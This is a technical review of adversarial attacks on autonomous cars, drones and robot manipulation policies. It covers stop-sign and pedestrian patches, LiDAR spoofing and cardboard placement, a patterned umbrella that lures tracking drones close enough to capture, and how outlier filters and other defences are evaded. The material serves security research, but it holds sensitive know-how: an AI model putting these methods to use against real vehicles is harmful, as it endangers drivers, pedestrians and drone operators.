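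Reacting to a single detection makes it harder to hide real objects from a car, but also makes the car more likely to brake for false ones. If a phantom obstacle has an independent 10% chance of appearing in each frame, a car that reacts to one detection brakes for it 96% of the time, while a car that needs three in a row brakes only 2.5% of the time.

Merging scans has the same effect as treating an object as present if any one scan detects it. Xu and colleagues' quadrotor combines its last five clouds, so an attack with an independent 90% chance of removing a tree from each cloud removes it from the merged input only 59% of the time. A false point with an independent 10% chance of appearing in each cloud appears in the merged input 41% of the time.

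### Stop signs and cameras

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether patterns that hide stop signs from camera-based detectors make a car run the sign.

1. They printed full-size signs with patterns from earlier attacks and filmed them from the road at distances from 45 metres down to 4.
2. They ran the videos through four detectors and calculated how often each one found the sign in each of nine distance bands.
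3. In a driving simulator, they deleted the sign from the detector's output at random, at the rate measured for the current distance.
4. A tracker, a planner from the open-source driving system Baidu Apollo and conventional controllers then drove the simulated car.

The detectors missed the altered signs 5% to 71% of the time, averaged over the distance bands. The car still stopped in every run, ten at each of three speeds between 25 and 35 miles per hour.

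The 71% figure for the RP2 attack on the YOLOv2 detector exaggerates what the attack achieved. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the detector found the sign.

| Distance | Clean sign | Sign with RP2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 m | 100 | 58.2 |
| 5 to 10 m | 100 | 90.0 |
| 10 to 15 m | 71.3 | 76.2 |
| 15 to 20 m | 31.3 | 34.6 |
| 20 to 45 m | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |

Five of the nine distance bands lie beyond 20 metres, where the detector couldn't find even the clean sign, but each counts as a nearly perfect success for the attack. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. The attack reduced detection only in the last 10 metres, when the car was already braking.

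Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's movement. A sign of width W at distance D appears s = fW/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If the car drives at a constant speed, the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s², so the sign is small for most of the approach. Earlier attacks weighted every size equally when optimising the pattern. The redesigned attacks weight the sizes by 1/s² and concentrate on the distances between where the detector would first detect the sign and where the car has to start braking.

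The redesigned attack raised violations from zero to about 70% over all the combinations of detector and speed that the researchers compared. On the newer YOLOv5 detector, its average success rate was 62%, lower than RP2's 71%, yet the car ran the stop sign in 80% of runs at 30 miles per hour and in all runs at 35. At 25 miles per hour, the car can brake later and gets a closer look at the sign. It ran the sign in only 10% of those runs, and only after the researchers had adjusted the pattern further.

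The original finding of zero violations also depends on the tracker. The researchers varied the number of consecutive detections that start a track, the number of consecutive misses that end it, and how hard the car brakes. Across these settings, the original attack on YOLOv5 succeeded in 18% of runs on average. It reached 50% with a tracker that drops objects after five missed frames and a car that brakes gently. The redesigned attack succeeded in 98% of runs, even though one of the trackers keeps objects for 40 missed frames. Keeping tracks longer doesn't help if the attack prevents the tracker from starting a track for the sign.

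The finding does not hold for pedestrians either. A T-shirt pattern from an earlier study already caused collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned pattern raised this to 82%.

These simulations also delete detections independently in each frame. Real misses probably come in clusters, which make a tracker more likely to lose the sign, so the simulations may understate the risk from moderately successful attacks.

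### When a rule overrules the network

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked complete driving agents without changing their code. They chose three agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition in which driving programs navigate a simulated town. All three use cameras and no LiDAR. The researchers assumed the attacker knows the weights of an agent's neural network but not the rest of its software, and can place a printed patch in the scene.

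Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents. The patch stopped TCP only when the researchers corrected for how lighting and camera resolution change its appearance.

Patches designed to steer the car the wrong way failed on TCP and NEAT, although they did cause the networks to make wrong predictions. In both agents, the network predicts a series of waypoints, from which the agent calculates a steering angle. A PID controller, which continually corrects the difference between a desired value and the actual one, turns this angle into a steering command. But if the waypoints lead too far from the next GPS target on the route, the agent ignores them and steers towards the target.

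When the researchers switched off TCP's rules, the patch made the car leave its lane, which confirmed the cause. NEAT still followed the bend with its rules off, probably because its PID controller smoothed out the error. When the researchers replaced NEAT's steering angle with a constant value, the controller passed that value on and the car left its lane. The controller therefore seems to smooth out weak or brief errors but not large, lasting ones.

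The GPS rule protects the car because it uses information that the attacker can't change under this threat model. It checks only the direction of travel, so a patch that makes the car stop doesn't violate it. For steering, Wong and colleagues calculated that the GPS rules alone make an attack on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the test town, so an attack might still work in up to 70%. The experiments used only two of those locations, so they show how the rule works but not how often it would protect a car.

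### Clean LiDAR and corrupted cameras

A second sensor might offer similar protection. The driving agents TransFuser and InterFuser both feed camera images and LiDAR points into a neural network that plans the car's path. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) simulated three attacks on the cameras of both agents in the CARLA simulator and left the LiDAR data untouched.

- Blur, as if sound waves had shaken the camera's image stabiliser
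- Ghost objects, which are small changes to the pixels that make detectors report things that aren't there
- Coloured stripes, as if electromagnetic interference had disturbed the camera's circuits

The simulator runs at 20 frames per second, and the attack altered every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh. The table gives the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each offence. The results for ghost objects and stripes are from the strongest version tested.

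| Attack | Frames altered | TransFuser | InterFuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 74 |
| Blur | Every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur | Every 4th | 18 | 26 |
| Blur | Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Ghost objects | Every frame | 5 | 50 |
| Ghost objects | Every 4th | 22 | 35 |
| Ghost objects | Every 11th | 60 | 42 |
| Stripes | Every frame | 0.3 | 60 |
| Stripes | Every 4th | 100 | 13 |
| Stripes | Every 11th | 22 | 100 |

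Neither agent withstood constant blur, even with a clean point cloud. With stripes in every frame, TransFuser covered about 3 metres of the 1,130-metre route.

Altering one frame in eleven was sometimes enough to cause an accident. Hiding an obstacle so infrequently would hardly matter in the 30-frame example, but these agents turn sensor data directly into a planned path, so a single bad frame can immediately affect the steering or speed.

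The smaller differences in the table are hard to interpret because all the scores come from one route and a single offence changes a score a lot. Hitting a vehicle multiplies it by 0.6 and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7, so a score of 60 means that the agent finished the route but hit one vehicle. Stripes in every fourth frame did not lower TransFuser's score, while stripes in every eleventh frame removed most of it, presumably because of where they fell. InterFuser scored higher under one version of the attack than without an attack, because on clean images it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time.

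Sahu and colleagues credit InterFuser's better results to a safety controller that restricts its actions. The controller may have helped against ghost objects, but it made little difference under constant blur. The study does not show what would happen if someone attacked the LiDAR but not the cameras.

### A drone that follows a shrinking box

Some consumer drones can follow and film a person. A neural network draws a box around the person in each camera image, and the drone moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) exploits this rule with a patterned umbrella. The person being followed opens the umbrella towards the drone, and the network draws a small box inside it. The drone reacts as if the person were walking away and flies closer.

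The drone's final distance follows from the geometry of the camera. Let f be the focal length, s_h the size of the person, s_u the size of the umbrella and d₀ the original distance. The drone tries to keep the box at its original size of f·s_h/d₀ pixels. If the pattern reduces the box to a fraction r of the umbrella's width, then at distance d the box is r·f·s_u/d pixels wide. The drone stops approaching when the two are equal, at

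d = r·(s_u/s_h)·d₀

(The paper in one place defines r as a ratio of areas, but its proof uses lengths, as here.) If the umbrella is 0.6 times the size of the person and the box covers half of the umbrella's width, a drone that starts 10 metres away ends up 3 metres away.

Feedback usually corrects a robot's errors, but here the feedback includes a wrong size measurement, so the controller, working as designed, moves the drone to the wrong position.

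The attack has to keep working as the umbrella grows in the camera's view, so the researchers simulated the umbrella at a series of shrinking distances and optimised the pattern for all of them. They also trained the pattern to keep the network's confidence high, because a drone may ignore a box with low confidence.

Xie and colleagues built their own tracking drone and attacked it with full knowledge of the network. In real flights, the attack always pulled the drone close enough for a person to capture it, interfere with its sensors or make it crash. They also tested three commercial drones without access to their software: the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI NEO and the HoverAir X1. The attack pulled these drones closer too, and in full demonstrations it led to their capture or a crash.

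The network keeps following the right target throughout the attack, so a test that only counts lost targets would not detect it. Losing the target would be less harmful, because the operator could select the person again. A shrinking box would not affect a drone that measured distance with LiDAR in the same way, but the drone could make the same mistake if an attacker falsified the distances.

### LiDAR errors that change a plan

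A LiDAR detector can also mislead the planner even when it finds the right object. Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, placed pieces of cardboard around a parked car. The detector still found the car but misjudged its position by up to about a metre and sometimes got its heading badly wrong. A second network, which predicts other vehicles' paths, then forecast that the parked car would pull out.

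Prediction made the initial error much larger. The researchers tested two prediction networks, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, each of which uses an object's last five positions and headings. Without an attack, the parked car's predicted path was 6.3 metres from the approaching car's planned path on average. Altering only the most recent of the five inputs reduced this distance to 2.7 metres for Trajectron++ and 3.9 metres for AgentFormer. Altering only the oldest input barely affected AgentFormer, for which the distance was 5.9 metres.

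That result simplified the attack. The researchers chose one point on the road, searched for errors in position and heading that would be dangerous when the car reached it, and looked for places to put the cardboard that would produce those errors. The attack didn't have to control the whole approach, so it was less sensitive to the car's speed.

In tests on 100 recorded street scenes, the attack made the parked car's predicted path cross the other car's planned path in up to 63% of cases. The paper calls this the collision rate, but it doesn't count actual crashes. In a separate analysis of 400 plans, the attack caused sudden braking, acceleration or a lane change in more than half.

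The team then tested two A3-sized pieces of cardboard on a real road, where a test car with LiDAR drove past a parked Tesla. An attack counted as successful if it moved the planned path by more than a metre on average.

| Position of parked car | 5 km/h | 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Right | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Cardboard in random positions never succeeded. But the researchers ran the driving software on LiDAR data they had already recorded, so the car apparently never carried out the altered plans. If it had braked, the LiDAR data would have been different from that moment on.

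*SoK* raises the more basic objection that Baidu Apollo smooths the paths of tracked objects and may skip prediction for those that move too slowly, which would include a parked car. If so, a simple speed check makes the attack fail on Apollo, even though both neural networks remain vulnerable. An attacker might get around the check by making the detected position jump enough to look like movement, but the smoothing would work against this.

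Simple rules can also make a perception error worse. *SoK* changed the label of a nearby vehicle from "car" to "motorcycle" in recorded data. The tracker treats these as separate kinds of object, so it started a new track. After half a second, it dropped the old track along with the car's history. The new track was too short for the prediction network to use, so the system stopped predicting where the car would go. The wrong label looks almost harmless on its own, because a planner has to avoid both cars and motorcycles.

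Combining sensors also had mixed effects. An object that an attack removes from the LiDAR data may still be visible to the camera, but only 4 of the 59 attacks on detection and localisation in the review had been tested on systems that combine sensors. When the researchers delayed the LiDAR data by one second, a detector that combines LiDAR with cameras missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead because the LiDAR and camera data no longer matched.

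The review also proposes a way around a limit on LiDAR spoofing. Faking a solid object less than 5 metres away is difficult because a near surface should return many points. An attacker could instead fake a moving vehicle farther away, so that the prediction network forecasts it cutting in front of the car. This attack remains a proposal and would require a phantom that stays convincing over many consecutive scans.

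### Which connections pass errors on?

The interface between perception and control can keep a perception error from reaching the controller if it checks the perception output against information the attacker can't change, or if it only responds to errors that last longer than the attacker can sustain them. It passes the error on if it treats a false output as a measurement, and it can enlarge the error by extrapolating from it. The same interface often blocks errors from some attacks and passes on or enlarges errors from others.

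| Connection | Tends to absorb | Tends to pass on |
|---|---|---|
| One detection triggers braking | Scattered misses | A single false object |
| Several detections in a row needed | Scattered false objects | Frequent misses |
| GPS rule for steering | Large deviations from the route | False reasons to stop |
| Path prediction | Errors in older positions | Errors in the latest position or heading |
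| Tracker that separates object types | Brief label changes | Label changes that last about half a second |
| Distance control by box size | Boxes with low confidence | Confident boxes of the wrong size |
| Encoder features fed to a policy | Changes in features that the policy ignores | Changes in features that the policy uses, whatever the label |

The last row matters most for a policy that acts on a point cloud, because the policy computes its action from the encoder's features without using a label. Suppose an encoder produces two features, z₁ and z₂, when a drone approaches a tree. A classifier calls the object a tree if z₁ is larger and a pole if z₂ is larger. The policy does not use this label and turns the drone away at 10·(z₁ + z₂) degrees per second.

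| Features | Label | Turning rate |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), no attack | Tree | 40 degrees per second |
| (1.9, 2.1) | Pole | 40 degrees per second |
| (0.9, 1.1) | Pole | 20 degrees per second |
| (1.5, 0.5) | Tree | 20 degrees per second |

In the second row, the attack fools the classifier but has no effect on the drone. The third row has the same wrong label. That error would make little difference to a planner that avoids trees and poles alike, but the policy turns only half as fast and may hit the tree. In the last row, the drone is in just as much danger, although the label is correct.

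## How robust are policies that take point clouds as direct input?

Policies that read point clouds directly cope well with a moved camera if the software has the camera's new position, and some tolerate random noise. Nobody seems to know whether they withstand an attacker. A limited search found no study that optimised a perturbation against such a policy, though one may exist.

The experiments below test policies under natural changes, such as a new camera angle, or random errors in the points. They all use robots that handle objects, mostly in simulation. Some of the policies learned by reinforcement and others by copying recorded demonstrations (imitation learning).

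### A moved camera

In *Point Cloud Models Improve Visual Robustness in Robotic Learners*, Peri, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared two inputs that contain much the same information. One policy received a coloured point cloud and the other an RGB-D image, which is a photograph with a depth value for each pixel. Both policies were trained in simulation with reinforcement learning and a world model. A world model is a network that predicts the results of actions, which lets the policy practise on the predictions.

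The researchers trained the policies with a fixed camera and fixed lighting, then tested them under 42 viewpoint conditions, three fields of view and six kinds of lighting. The table gives the average reward on two tasks.

| Task and input | Original | New viewpoints | New fields of view | New lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, point cloud | 325 | 280 | 257 | 259 |
| Lift a cube, RGB-D | 305 | 73 | 112 | 126 |
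| Pick a cube from clutter, point cloud | 358 | 286 | 246 | 349 |
| Pick a cube from clutter, RGB-D | 329 | 85 | 30 | 242 |

On the first task, new viewpoints reduced the RGB-D policy's reward by 76% and the point-cloud policy's by 14%. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 6%, which doesn't match its table.) On the second task, the researchers also trained all the policies until they succeeded more than 90% of the time. Turning the camera by more than about 6 degrees then reduced the RGB-D policies' success rate to zero, while the point-cloud policies kept working as long as the arm was clearly in view.

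With extra objects on the table, however, point clouds had no significant advantage over RGB-D images. A false object injected by an attacker is much more like an extra object than a new camera angle.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Point Cloud Matters*, ran a similar comparison on policies trained by imitation. They moved the camera by 5 or 10 degrees and averaged the success rates. A policy with PointNet, a point-cloud encoder, succeeded 40% of the time. A policy with SpUNet, another point-cloud encoder, succeeded 21% of the time, only slightly more than the 18% for one with ResNet, a standard image network. Most of the advantage in this test was therefore specific to PointNet.

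The use of world coordinates, which have a fixed origin in the room, probably explains much of the robustness to viewpoint. Peri's team used the known camera position to convert every cloud to these coordinates. A cube on the table then has almost the same coordinates from any angle, although the camera sees a different side of it. Zhu's team also used world coordinates in its main experiments.

Point-cloud policies are much less robust without this conversion. According to Bezick and colleagues, the reinforcement-learning algorithm PointPatch RL often collapses when the camera moves, because it reads points in the camera's own coordinates. In *EquiForm*, Zhang and She (2026) report that DP3, a widely used imitation policy for point clouds, failed almost completely when they shifted the clouds without rotating them.

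A fixed camera needs calibrating only once, but a drone must estimate its position continuously. Peri and colleagues expect their system to fail with a moving camera. An attack that corrupts the position estimate, such as D-SLAMSpoof, could also bring back the shifts that world coordinates remove.

### Colour and lighting

Many policies for robot arms also receive the colour of each point, so an attacker with a lamp could alter their input without moving any points. Zhu and colleagues measured how much these policies rely on colour. In one set of tasks, a PointNet policy succeeded 45% of the time with coordinates and colours, 38% with coordinates alone and 22% with colours alone.

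They also varied the lighting, image graininess and floor colour in a cube-stacking task. PointNet, the more robust encoder when the camera moved, saw its performance drop to almost zero when the appearance of the foreground changed, while SpUNet held up much better. A policy's robustness to one natural change is evidently a poor guide to its robustness to another.

*R3D* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested robustness to lighting on a real robot arm by shining a disco light on the scene. The table gives success rates over three tasks, with 150 trials in each condition.

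| Policy | Input | Normal light | Disco light |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3D | Point cloud | 69% | 59% |
| ManiFlow | Point cloud | 47% | 41% |
| DP3 | Point cloud | 41% | 31% |
| π₀ | Images | 52% | 44% |
| Diffusion Policy | Images | 49% | 37% |

Hong and colleagues write that their own policy had the smallest drop, but the drops for ManiFlow and π₀ were both smaller. With this number of trials, the differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives no clear sign that point clouds protect a policy from changing light, though it didn't test colours chosen to cause a particular mistake.

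Xu and colleagues' quadrotor doesn't use colour, so this kind of attack wouldn't affect it.

### Turning every cloud to a standard pose

If the camera's position is unknown, software can instead rotate each cloud into a standard pose before passing it to the policy, a step called canonicalisation. Bezick and colleagues propose a version for reinforcement learning that uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the points are most spread out.

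1. It thins the cloud to a fixed number of points and subtracts their average position, so that the cloud is centred on zero.
2. It computes the covariance matrix Σ = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, where xᵢ is the i-th centred point and n is the number of points.
3. It takes the three eigenvectors of this matrix as axes. The first points along the greatest spread and the third along the least.
4. It chooses which end of each axis is positive. For the first two axes, it compares the points on either side of the centre, for example by counting them. The third then follows from the right-hand rule.
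5. It expresses every point in the new axes.

If the whole cloud turns, its axes turn with it, so the coordinates in step 5 stay the same. Bezick and colleagues prove this for any rotation and shift, provided that the cloud's spread differs along the three axes and the comparison in step 4 doesn't end in a tie.

The paper trains policies on three simulated tasks (threading a needle through a hole, pushing coloured spheres aside with a surgical robot, and turning a tap) and then tests them with the camera moved. On the two surgical tasks, the policies with canonicalisation performed nearly as well as before and outperformed plain PointPatch RL. On the tap task, they did about as well as plain PointPatch RL, probably because both policies also received the robot's state directly. The paper shows these results only as curves, without success rates to compare with other work.

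Training with randomly moved cameras was a weaker alternative. It made the policy less sensitive to viewpoint, but the policy never learned the needle task.

Bezick and colleagues also recorded two real tabletop scenes from several positions and measured the average distance from points in a new view to the nearest points in the original view. Canonicalisation reduced this distance from 68 to 5 millimetres in the first scene and from 24 to 3 millimetres in the second. They had removed the background beforehand, and no robot acted on these point clouds.

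In this form, the method would work poorly on a drone. LiDAR records points relative to the drone, and subtracting their average position removes the information about where the drone is relative to them. If the only visible object is a tree, the cloud looks the same whether the tree is 2 metres away or 5, apart from differences in which points the LiDAR records.

### How a few points could turn the axes

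The proof covers movements of the whole cloud, but an attacker may move just a few points. Bezick and colleagues did not test such an attack, so what follows is an inference from the method.

Consider a scene from above, with 1,000 points centred on zero. The variance of the points is v₁ along the x axis and a smaller v₂ along the y axis, so the first principal axis is x. An attacker takes ten points from near the centre and moves five of them to (1, 1) and five to (−1, −1), in metres. The centre stays where it was, but x and y now have a covariance c of about 10/1,000 = 0.01. The first axis turns by an angle θ, where

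tan 2θ = 2c / (v₁ − v₂)

| v₁ | v₂ | Rotation of the axes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 5.7 degrees |
| 0.11 | 0.10 | 31.7 degrees |

Moving 1% of the points therefore turns a nearly square scene by 32 degrees. The other 990 points stay in place but get new coordinates, so the policy's input contains the kind of rotation the method is supposed to remove. The covariance grows with the square of the distance, so an attacker needs more points if the software discards those outside a small workspace. At half the distance, the same covariance requires 40 points instead of 10.

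Step 4 may be even easier to attack. Suppose 503 points lie on one side of the centre and 497 on the other. If the attacker pushes four points across the centre, the counts become 499 and 501, and the axis reverses. The right-hand rule then reverses the third axis too, which rotates the whole cloud by 180 degrees. If the four points were already close to the centre, the attacker only has to move them by millimetres.

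Bezick and colleagues tested three ways of weighting the points in this comparison. All three worked equally well on the real scenes, but they would probably behave very differently under attack. If points are weighted by their squared distance from the centre, a single false point at 3 metres counts as much as 100 points at 30 centimetres. If they are weighted by the fourth power of the distance, it counts as much as 10,000. The third method weights points by the inverse of the distance, so those very close to the centre count the most.

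According to the paper, the guarantee fails when two axes have equal spread or the comparison ends in a tie, but such cases are rare in practice. That claim is reasonable for ordinary scenes, but an attacker would look for scenes close to these cases, where a small change has a large effect.

### Noise and missing points

Zhang and She examined what random noise does to canonicalisation in imitation learning. They started from an earlier system, Canonical Policy, in which a neural network estimates the standard pose. With T as the estimated rotation and shift, O as the observation and π as the policy, the robot's action is

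T·π(T⁻¹O)

The system uses the transform T to rotate the scene into the standard pose, chooses an action there, and rotates the action back. Noise can therefore cause errors by changing either the points or T. If T is off by 15 degrees and the policy still chooses nearly the same action in the standard pose, the robot's movement will also be off by about 15 degrees.

Zhang and She prove that once noise is added, two views of the same object generally no longer end up in the same standard pose, because adding fresh noise after a rotation gives a different cloud from rotating one that is already noisy. They don't prove how large the difference is, so the experiments have to show how much it matters.

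EquiForm adds a cleaning step before the pose estimate. For each point x, it finds the average position x̄ of the 16 nearest neighbours and estimates the direction n at right angles to the surface. It then moves the point towards the surface:

x ← x − n·nᵀ(x − x̄)

A second update moves points along the surface to space them more evenly. EquiForm also uses contrastive learning, training its encoder to produce similar features for a cloud and a damaged copy of it.

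On 16 simulated tasks without added noise, EquiForm succeeded 66.6% of the time, compared with 56.6% for Canonical Policy and 42.3% for DP3. The abstract's improvement of 17.2% appears to be the average of the gains over the two other methods, and the gain over Canonical Policy, the stronger of them, was 10 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the cleaning step, which on its own raised success from 56.4% to 65.9% in a separate comparison. Contrastive learning alone raised it to 57.2%.

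Zhang and She then added Gaussian noise to the points in seven of the harder tasks. All three policies got worse, but EquiForm succeeded more often than the others at every noise level. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.08 in the cloud's coordinates, the cleaning step still kept successive clouds fairly similar.

The formula suggests why this would work less well against an attacker. If one point on a flat table is 2 centimetres too high and its neighbours are correct, the update puts it back on the table. Random errors in the neighbours mostly cancel, since averaging 16 independent errors reduces their typical size to a quarter. But if an attacker raises a whole patch of the table by 2 centimetres, the neighbours of a point in the middle of the patch are also 2 centimetres too high, so x − x̄ has no component along n and the update doesn't move the point back.

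The same averaging could harm a drone even without an attack. If a thin wire reflects only a few pulses, most of the 16 nearest neighbours of each wire point may belong to the background, and the update would pull the wire points towards it.

Zhang and She also assume that the robot's measurements of its own position are accurate. This is plausible for an arm with sensors in its joints, but much less so for a drone that calculates its position from the same LiDAR.

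### Training on damaged clouds

Hong and colleagues corrupted the point clouds during training instead of cleaning them afterwards. They removed a random 0–80% of the points from each training sample and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to the coordinates (2 millimetres, if the unit is the metre). They also varied the colours, the order of the points and the robot's joint measurements.

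The table gives the success rate averaged over three simulated tasks in clean scenes and three in scenes with distracting objects and varied lighting.

| Changes during training | Clean scenes | Distracting scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 46% |
| Noise on the points | 81% | 53% |
| Missing points | 82% | 58% |
| All five changes | 88% | 66% |

Adding noise to the training data and removing points from it each helped on its own, and removing points helped more in the distracting scenes. The researchers did neither during testing, so the results show that damaged training data helps a policy deal with new scenes, but not how the policy would perform with a damaged sensor.

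Removing points at random is also a very different test from removing them deliberately. Suppose a cup contributes 50 of the 1,024 points in a cloud. If each point independently has an 80% chance of being removed, the probability of losing all 50 is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000, so training will almost never include a cloud without the cup. An attacker can remove the whole cup by deleting those 50 points, which are less than 5% of the cloud.

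### Why a chosen perturbation is a harder test

A similar calculation applies to noise. Suppose a policy's steering command depends smoothly on a cloud of 1,024 points, and random noise with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres affects every coordinate. Most of the noise cancels out, because some points push the command to the left and others to the right. For small changes, the typical effect on the command is

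σ·‖∇a‖

where σ is the standard deviation and ∇a is the gradient of the command with respect to the coordinates. An attacker who moves the points along the gradient gets the same effect from a change with a total L2 length of σ. Spread evenly over the points, that is about 0.6 millimetres each. The noise moves a typical point by more than 3 centimetres. A policy can therefore pass a demanding noise test and still react to a chosen change that is more than 50 times smaller.

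Moving the camera is an even narrower test of robustness. It rotates and shifts a rigid scene, a change that six numbers can describe, and it also hides some surfaces and reveals others. An attacker who can move every point in a 1,024-point cloud has far more freedom, with 3,072 coordinates to change.

In simulated walking robots that observe state vectors, learned attacks also did far more harm than random noise with the same budget. There is little reason to expect point-cloud policies to be immune, although the gap between learned attacks and random noise could be much larger or smaller for them.

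Downsampling a point cloud may make a policy more vulnerable to false points. Farthest point sampling spreads points evenly over the scene, which improved learning in experiments by Bezick and colleagues. But it always keeps a point that is farther from all the others than the final spacing, because no other point would cover that region. An isolated false point inside the workspace will therefore reach the policy. Zhang and She observed a related problem with random noise, where farthest point sampling made successive clouds less similar.

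Hong's team used farthest point sampling to prepare its training data but switched to uniform random sampling on the real robot because it is faster. The robot's cameras produced 200,000 to 400,000 points, of which the software kept 8,192. A single false point would therefore have only a 2% to 4% chance of reaching the policy. This protection would disappear if an attacker added several hundred points.

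### The missing attack experiments

The closest attacks on manipulation robots don't perturb the point cloud directly. *DP-Attacker* alters the camera images that an imitation policy receives, and *AdvGrasp* (2025) alters the shape of the object to be grasped. A new shape can make an object physically harder to hold, so a failed grasp wouldn't prove that the point-cloud encoder made an error.

This work and the attacks on image-based reinforcement learning, such as SEBA, make it likely that an attack on a point-cloud policy would succeed. However, this work doesn't estimate how many points the attacker would have to change. The attacks on PointNet classifiers come closer to providing an estimate, since they work on the same kind of input and sometimes on the same encoder, but their results show the effect on predicted labels rather than on a robot's behaviour.

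The encoder is also likely to change. PointNet became the usual choice partly because DP3's developers found that larger encoders performed much worse. Hong and colleagues traced those failures to a bug in widely used software. The software controls the robot with a smoothed copy of the network, but it did not update the averages that the copy needs for batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling a network's internal values. Fixing the bug raised the success rate of Uni3D, a larger encoder, from 0% to 62% on three tasks, and that of PointNet with batch normalisation from 1% to 55%.

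R3D therefore uses a larger encoder, which keeps separate features for many small patches of the cloud instead of taking one maximum over all the points. Its action network can then give more weight to the patches that matter for the task. An attacker can no longer use a single point to set a feature for the whole scene, but may be able to make the network give a false patch too much weight. Peri and colleagues average the features of 64 regions, so one false region has limited influence unless its features are extreme. Neither team tested whether its design makes an attack harder.

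Larger encoders also give an attacker an easier starting point, because engineers rarely train them from scratch. In one of Hong's comparisons, pretraining the encoder to segment scenes into objects raised the policy's success rate from 72% to 82%. If the pretrained encoder is public, an attacker can optimise an adversarial point cloud against it without access to the robot. Developers usually train their copy further, which changes its features, so the attack would also have to work on the changed encoder.

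## Can the perception side be defended?

Existing defences stop many known attacks on point-cloud classifiers, but several have failed completely against adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. Some defences also delete or alter points that a drone needs. Nearly all the evidence comes from networks that label single objects, mostly on ModelNet40, though one study protects a network that labels every point in a street scene.

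### Filtering out isolated points

The simplest defences delete points that look out of place. Statistical outlier removal (SOR) does this in three steps.

1. For each point i, it computes dᵢ, the average distance to the k nearest neighbours.
2. It computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of these distances over the whole cloud.
3. It keeps point i only if dᵢ < μ + α·σ, where α is a constant near 1.

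Statistical outlier removal (SOR) suits attacks that move each point separately and so leave outliers. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *APC*, tested SOR on a PointNet trained on ModelNet40. Under the 2018 attack that moves points, the filter raised accuracy from 0% to 85.4%. Under HiT-ADV, which bends whole regions smoothly, it raised accuracy only from 0.9% to 16.7%. It also did little against the removal of important points (36.1% without the filter, 38.6% with it), because it can't restore missing points. On clean objects, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 87.6% to 86.3%.

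The filter could do much more harm on a drone. If the mean neighbour distance and the standard deviation are both 0.05 metres and α is 1, the threshold is 0.10 metres. If the returns from a wire lie 0.3 metres apart, each of its points is at least 0.3 metres from its nearest neighbours, so the filter deletes the whole wire, which the drone must avoid.

That spacing is realistic, since the points on a thin vertical cable 10 metres from a VLP-16 are at least 35 centimetres apart. With this threshold, the filter would delete the cable beyond about 3 metres.

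An attacker can get past the same filter by placing false points close together. Three false points spaced 0.05 metres apart have a neighbour distance of 0.05 metres with k = 2, so the filter keeps all three.

The attacker can also raise the threshold, because μ and σ are calculated from a cloud that includes the attacker's points. In a cloud of 1,000 points, one false point 10 metres from everything else raises σ to about 0.32 metres and the threshold to 0.38 metres. The filter deletes that point but keeps other stray points up to 0.38 metres from their neighbours, and it would also keep most of the wire. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in an experiment.

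### Adaptive attacks on early defences

DUP-Net, a defence from 2019, runs SOR and then PU-Net, a network that adds points to fill in the surface. It seemed to work very well when the attacker targeted only the classifier, keeping 84.5% accuracy, compared with 86.3% on clean objects.

Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, repeated the test with an attacker who knew about the defence. SOR obstructs gradient attacks because it either keeps or deletes each point, and this choice has no useful gradient. The researchers found a way around this obstacle.

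1. They ran the filter and recorded which points survived.
2. They treated that list as fixed and computed the gradient through PU-Net and PointNet.
3. They moved the surviving points, ran the filter again and repeated the process.

The adaptive attack reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to 0%, although it had to distort the objects more than the attack on the classifier alone, with an average L2 displacement of 1.62 compared with 0.77. Even ordinary projected gradient descent, without the adaptive steps, reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4% when each coordinate could change by up to 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

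The same team attacked GvG-PointNet++, which predicts the object's centre from each local region of the cloud and ignores any region whose prediction is too far off. The original evaluation attacked only the predicted label, which left accuracy at 16.9% with an L2 budget of 0.16. When the attack also kept the predicted centres close to the true centre, accuracy fell to 4.4%.

The opposite strategy, making the network ignore so many regions that too little of the object remained, also worked. The attack did this by spoiling the predicted centres, and with a budget of 0.05 per coordinate it reduced accuracy to 0%. The 100% success rates that Sun and colleagues report for their adaptive attacks depend on the budget. At 0.01 per coordinate, GvG-PointNet++ still labelled 17.9% of objects correctly.

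### Restoring the surface

A defence can try to recover the object's original shape instead of deleting suspicious points. IF-Defense uses a network trained on clean shapes to represent the object as an implicit function, which estimates whether any given position in space is inside the object, with the surface as the boundary between inside and outside.

1. The network compresses the suspicious cloud into a code that describes a complete shape.
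2. An optimiser moves the points towards the surface of that shape in many small steps.
3. The classifier labels the restored cloud.

In tests by Jung and colleagues, PointNet averaged 80.6% accuracy under eleven attacks with IF-Defense, compared with 65.8% with SOR. Even against HiT-ADV, accuracy with IF-Defense was 83.6%. The defense lowered accuracy on clean ModelNet40 objects by 2.8 percentage points.

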